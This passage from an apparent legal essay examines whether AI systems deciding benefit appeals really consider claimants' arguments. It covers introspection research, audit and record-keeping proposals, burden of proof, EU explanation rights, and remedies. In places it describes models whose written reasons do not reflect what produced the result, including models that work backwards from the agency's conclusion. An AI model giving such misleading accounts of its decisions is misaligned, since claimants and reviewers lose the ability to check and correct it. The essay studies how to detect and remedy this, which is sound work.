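These rules treat written reasons as evidence of what a judge considered. Psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people can report their reasons reliably. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described the best-known demonstration in 1977, in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

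The same year, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran an experiment that more closely resembles deciding an appeal. Students assessed a job applicant from a file, and the experimenters varied details such as whether she had been in a car accident. The students' accounts of what had influenced them mostly did not match the measured effects, except when they judged her intelligence. Their accounts did match the guesses of people who had never assessed the file. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a decision with a general theory of what would influence anyone. The outsider test for language models, in which an unrelated model writes the reasons, checks whether models do the same.

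Critics thought this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that participants could not have noticed the effects by introspection, because each had met only one version of the materials and the effects appeared only when researchers compared groups. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts much better during a task than when asked afterwards. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right that position was not their reason for choosing a pair of stockings. If they looked from left to right and kept the latest pair whenever they found no difference, position influenced their choice through the order of inspection, without being a reason for it.

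Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tried a different method in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified their choice with details found only in the rejected photograph, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. But the choices didn't matter much, the faces were often similar, and some people may have been too polite to object. Others may have come to like the face they were holding and sincerely given reasons they didn't have when they made the original choice.

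None of these experiments involved a judge writing a decision with the case file available, so they don't establish how often judicial reasons mislead. But they make it hard to argue that human reasons are faithful and a model's are not. In Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn's war crimes experiment, which Posner and Saran later repeated with GPT-4o, the defendant's character influenced federal judges who never mentioned sympathy in their reasons.

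### Whether the law should ask more of machines

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that much of American administrative law exists because human reasoning is opaque. Judges could not check how expert officials reached their conclusions, so they demanded records, hearings and explanations instead. Lawyers reached three such settlements, each adding procedure, after the railways, the New Deal and the arrival of computer modelling. These procedures hold officials to account for what they claim to have done, and experienced officials learn to write reasons that survive review whatever they actually thought.

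A model differs from a person because engineers can inspect it. Caputo suggests that interpretability might one day reveal whether a model was really reasoning about an alternative that a member of the public had proposed. Courts could then review the substance of a decision and drop some of the paperwork that substitutes for that review. He calls this part of his proposal speculative, which is fair because nobody has yet traced a party's argument through a model to a verdict. But rerunning a case with changed arguments already works, and it is the main practical support for his position.

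For now, Caputo proposes that agencies keep a Model and System Dossier, which would record each system's purpose, data, test results, known failures and changes. If an agency kept the dossier properly and had independent auditors verify it, judges would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. A challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw, but not just by asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

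This "deference to audit" would help less with Garrity's complaint than with most, because an audit covers the whole system and he is asking about one decision. If an audit missed that the imaginary system did not consider handwritten payslips, the farm worker would face a new presumption in place of the old one. It would be better to let the audit settle general questions, such as the system's error rate, and leave open whether the system considered a particular argument.

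Caputo also expects oversight to become cheap, because checking work generally costs less than producing it and one audit can serve many decisions. He says his proposal fails if audit costs rise in step with the complexity of the systems. Garrity's removal test took 800 runs to check a decision that took one, so the claim that checking costs less is wrong by a wide margin for proof about a single case. The claim that one audit can serve many decisions is more promising. A separate model could compare every decision with a list of the claimant's arguments, using roughly one more run per decision, and reviewers could reserve the removal test for appeals where the decision had left an argument unanswered.

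One can also object to extending the courts' presumption to machines at all. The 1941 Court relied on officials' conscience and discipline, and officials also have careers and reputations to lose. A language model has nothing comparable at stake. The other reason for the rule is that interrogation could intimidate officials or distract them from other cases, but running a model 800 times has neither effect on it. On this view, *Morgan* may still protect the human referee who signs a draft, but it should not protect the draft itself.

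A defender of the machines can reply that we may presume a thing reliable because of its track record, as we do with a thermometer, without assuming it has a conscience. English courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. This presumption failed worst in the prosecutions of sub-postmasters, which relied on the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting software. Hundreds were convicted, and defendants struggled to get the records that would have exposed the faults. So a good track record can justify a presumption of reliability, but only if someone has measured it and the other side can get the evidence needed to rebut the presumption.

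### Whether anyone needs the explanation

Some philosophers think the search for a model's real reasons is misguided. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which justify the act. They think a reliable system's decisions need only good normative reasons. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. People would trust a transparent formula for allocating donated organs less if it marked patients down for driving a red sports car.

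They draw a parallel with American appeals, in which the higher court asks whether the trial judge made an error and whether the stated reasons are sound, and does not look for the judge's true motives. This is broadly how appeals work, but an appeal court can leave motives unexamined because it presumes that the trial judge listened to both sides. The comparison assumes that an AI decision-maker also listens to both sides, which Garrity disputes.

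Justification would still help him, because there is no good reason to dismiss an appeal against a late notice. It is least useful in close cases. A competent judge could justify either result on a contested question of "good cause", so a sound justification for dismissing Hallam's appeal would not show whether anyone had weighed her side. Close cases are also the ones in which a hearing is most likely to change the outcome.

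Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that even if only outcomes matter, explanations are worth having because people work badly with systems they can't follow. In one experiment he cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time alone and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when it disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters did worse at assessing job candidates with a more accurate assistant than with a less accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. So a tribunal cannot assume that a referee and a good model together will decide better than either alone.

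These experiments show that people use advice poorly, but not that explanations would fix this, and Buijsman concedes that current explanations often fall short. He proposes that a person make the decision and be able to explain it without referring to the model, which would be limited to helping in other ways. This would suit a system that flags a missing payslip better than one that drafts the whole ruling. It also relies on people's accounts of their own reasons, in which psychologists have found weaknesses.

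Even if people aren't honest about their reasons, there is a case for asking more proof of machines, because we can test a machine at modest cost and without harming it, and one model may repeat the same mistake in thousands of appeals. The main danger is that strict rules would lead agencies to go back to using officials whom nobody can test. Claimants would be worse off if those officials made worse decisions, so the law should require only the extra records and tests that an agency can realistically provide.

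### What an agency has to keep

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a government system be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it, so that the same input gives the same output. It also recommends that agencies keep careful records and use version control, including for the model's parameters. Taken literally, the reproducibility requirement is too strict for many language models, whose answers to the same input can vary even at a temperature of zero. An agency should instead be able to reproduce the distribution of outcomes, so that a file that won 70 per cent of the time in March still wins about 70 per cent of the time in October.

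| Record | What nobody can do without it |
|---|---|
| Original submission, scans and every summary | Find where an argument disappeared |
| Exact context, including instructions and retrieved passages | Rerun the decision, or change one argument and nothing else |
| The same model version, kept available | Test the system that decided the case |
| Temperature, other settings and surrounding software | Measure sampling noise as it was at the time |
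| Full chain of thought, as well as the published decision | Compare the two, or recompute the model's internal values for that run |
| What the official opened, changed and signed, with times | Judge whether a person considered the papers |

Most of these are small text files. The model is harder to keep, because many agencies rent one and the vendor decides when to retire it. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis had finished testing it, and a claimant may need longer than a research team. The contract should require the vendor to keep each version running until the appeal period ends, or to deposit the weights with someone who can test them. If the vendor will do neither, the agency should not use the model for decisions that people have a right to challenge.

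Agencies should also record updates, since a new version of a system can change how a rule works in practice even if no one has amended the rule. Caputo would require notice of any change that substantially alters outcomes, reasoning or the treatment of particular groups. An agency could detect changes in reasoning by running the same test appeals before and after each update. If payslips began to count for more and postmarks for less, for example, claimants would need to know so that they could send the right evidence.

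### Who runs the tests and who must prove what

The agency holds the records but has an interest in the result. For whole systems, Caputo recommends audit teams inside agencies, outside bodies such as the US Government Accountability Office, and a central office for the systems that matter most. For a single appeal, the reviewing tribunal could appoint a neutral expert. Both sides would agree on the edited files, the number of runs and the size of effect that counts before anyone saw a result. If the vendor claimed trade secrecy, the judge could limit access to the court and the experts.

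The agency should normally pay. Landau and colleagues point out that people on low incomes already struggle to contest benefit decisions, and that free legal services have very little capacity. If Garrity had to prove neglect by experiment, in practice he could not prove it.

But agencies can't run 800 tests whenever someone loses. The German and Strasbourg cases offer a sensible threshold. A claimant would have to identify an argument that could have decided the case and that the written reasons omit or plainly fail to answer. The agency would then have to produce its records and show that the argument was properly considered. If it had destroyed the records, the tribunal should assume they would have helped the claimant.

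Some arithmetic shows why an omission should start the inquiry but may not be enough to end it. In odds form, Bayes's rule is

$$\frac{P(I\mid E)}{P(C\mid E)}=\frac{P(I)}{P(C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid I)}{P(E\mid C)}$$

where $I$ means that the system ignored a central argument, $C$ that it considered it, and $E$ is the new evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that audits find a system ignoring a central argument in 5 per cent of appeals. Its written reasons omit the argument in 60 per cent of those appeals and in 6 per cent of the rest. An omission is then ten times as likely if the system ignored the argument, which raises the probability that it did so from 5 to about 34 per cent.

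Now suppose that removing and strengthening the argument both fail to change the result, and that this happens 90 per cent of the time when a system ignored the argument and 15 per cent of the time when it did not. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability that the system ignored the argument rises to about 76 per cent, which is enough for a court that decides on the balance of probabilities. If the system ignored central arguments in only 1 per cent of appeals, the same evidence would bring the probability to 38 per cent.

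A presumption is in effect a belief about that starting figure. Courts have never measured it for human judges, but an agency can measure it for a model with test appeals in which the right answer is known. The agency can fairly use the figure to choose which appeals deserve expensive tests. Using it to reject Garrity's complaint in the end is less fair, because the agency would be answering him with evidence about other people's cases. The BVerfG made no such calculation in the carmaker's case and treated silence on a central, disputed fact as enough proof.

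### What a claimant in the European Union can obtain

European law gives people some of the information they would need. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15 lets people subject to such decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" (quoted in Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*).

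The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a customer was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) reports that the judges recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" whose main purpose is to let people contest the decision. A company must explain intelligibly how it actually used the person's data, and a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that the company might do this by explaining how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may have.

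That suggestion resembles the tests in which a reviewer changes one argument and reruns the case. It also partly answers Douglas, who argues that explanations of complex models are unreliable because the usual software builds a simpler approximation of the model. A rerun uses the model itself. It can show Garrity what would have happened with a payslip, though it won't reveal everything that influenced the decision.

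The word "solely" seriously limits this right. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that courts mostly use AI to assist judges, so the right would rarely apply there. An agency might likewise argue that a referee's signature takes Garrity's case outside Article 22. Garrity could cite *SCHUFA* (2023), in which the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied heavily on it. If referees approved nearly every draft unchanged, the same reasoning might cover the draft.

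Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, whether or not a machine made the decision. Garrity could therefore ask for the summary of his letter that went to the model, and check whether it included his two dates. It is less certain that he could get the model's chain of thought. In *YS* (2014), under the previous law, the Court of Justice held that facts about an applicant in an official's draft were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. In *Nowak* (2017) it took a broader view and held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were personal data too.

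The EU's AI Act covers more of the systems that agencies use. Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to listed high-risk systems, including those that help authorities grant or reclaim benefits and those that help courts research and apply the law, even when a human makes the decision. The article does not clearly entitle a claimant to the full context or to a rerun. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, but many appeals take longer than that.

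The Act as adopted in 2024 applied both provisions from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for listed high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest, which would delay the duty to keep logs. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, so a claimant should check which dates now apply before relying on it.

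### Fitting the remedy to the failure

When a court finds that a system did not consider an argument, the court has to decide how many decisions to undo. Caputo warns that cancelling every decision a flawed system made could leave millions of people waiting, many of them unaffected by the flaw. He would often let decisions stand while the agency corrected the problem, but not if the system had systematically refused people who qualified. For a demand like Garrity's, the agency should at least stop collecting the money in the meantime.

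A claimant should not have to prove that proper consideration would have changed the result. The BVerfG asked only whether it could rule out a more favourable decision for the carmaker, and it could not. Tests on a model can inform that question, but a low win rate should not count against the claimant if it comes from the system whose fairness is in doubt. The agency also should not simply rerun the same model and issue the result, because Garrity would then have a 70 per cent chance of winning just from a second draw.

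| Failure | Test that reveals it | Fitting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The argument never reached the decision-maker | Trace it from the original submission | A new decision from the original papers, and a search for other files that lost material at the same stage |
| It reached the model but had no effect | Remove it with any duplicates, then strengthen it | A new decision by a person who has not read the draft |
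| Style, order or an irrelevant fact changed the result | Reword the argument, reverse the order or change the irrelevant fact | A new decision, and an audit of similar appeals |
| The result varies from run to run | Repeat the unchanged file | A human decision whenever the runs disagree |
| The written reasons did not produce the result | Cure the stated defect and see whether the result changes | A new decision, since a new explanation alone would leave the old result in place |
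| The model worked backwards from the agency's conclusion | Change or remove that conclusion, and trace its effect inside the model if possible | A new decision with the agency's conclusion withheld |
| The official signed without considering the case | Check the access log, and plant errors in test drafts | A hearing before a different official |
| The agency kept too little to test | Ask for the records listed above | Set the decision aside unless other evidence shows proper consideration |
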